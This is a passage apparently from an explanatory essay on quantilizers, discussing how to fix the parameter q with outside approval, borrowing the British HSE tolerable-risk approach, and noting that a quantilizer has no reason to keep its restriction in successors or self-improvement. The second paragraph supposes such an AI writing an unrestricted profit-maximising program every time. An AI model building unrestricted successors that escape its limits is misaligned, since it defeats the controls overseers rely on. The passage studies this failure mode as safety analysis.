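A designer could resist this by fixing q before the system runs and requiring outside approval to change it. British practice also suggests a safer way to use L. HSE treats its limit as the top of a range in which risks may be tolerable, and operators whose risk is below the limit must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The formula for the smallest q instead gives the amount of selection that would use up the entire allowance. Under HSE's approach, an owner would have to justify every reduction in q by its benefits, even when the risk was well within the limit.

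Fixing q for an AI would not limit the systems it builds. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to use quantilization in its successors or to preserve it when it improves itself. The guarantee covers this risk only if people would rarely build an unrestricted maximiser in the same situation. Suppose one engineer in ten, asked to write a trading program, would write one that maximises profit without restriction. If such programs score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could write one every time.
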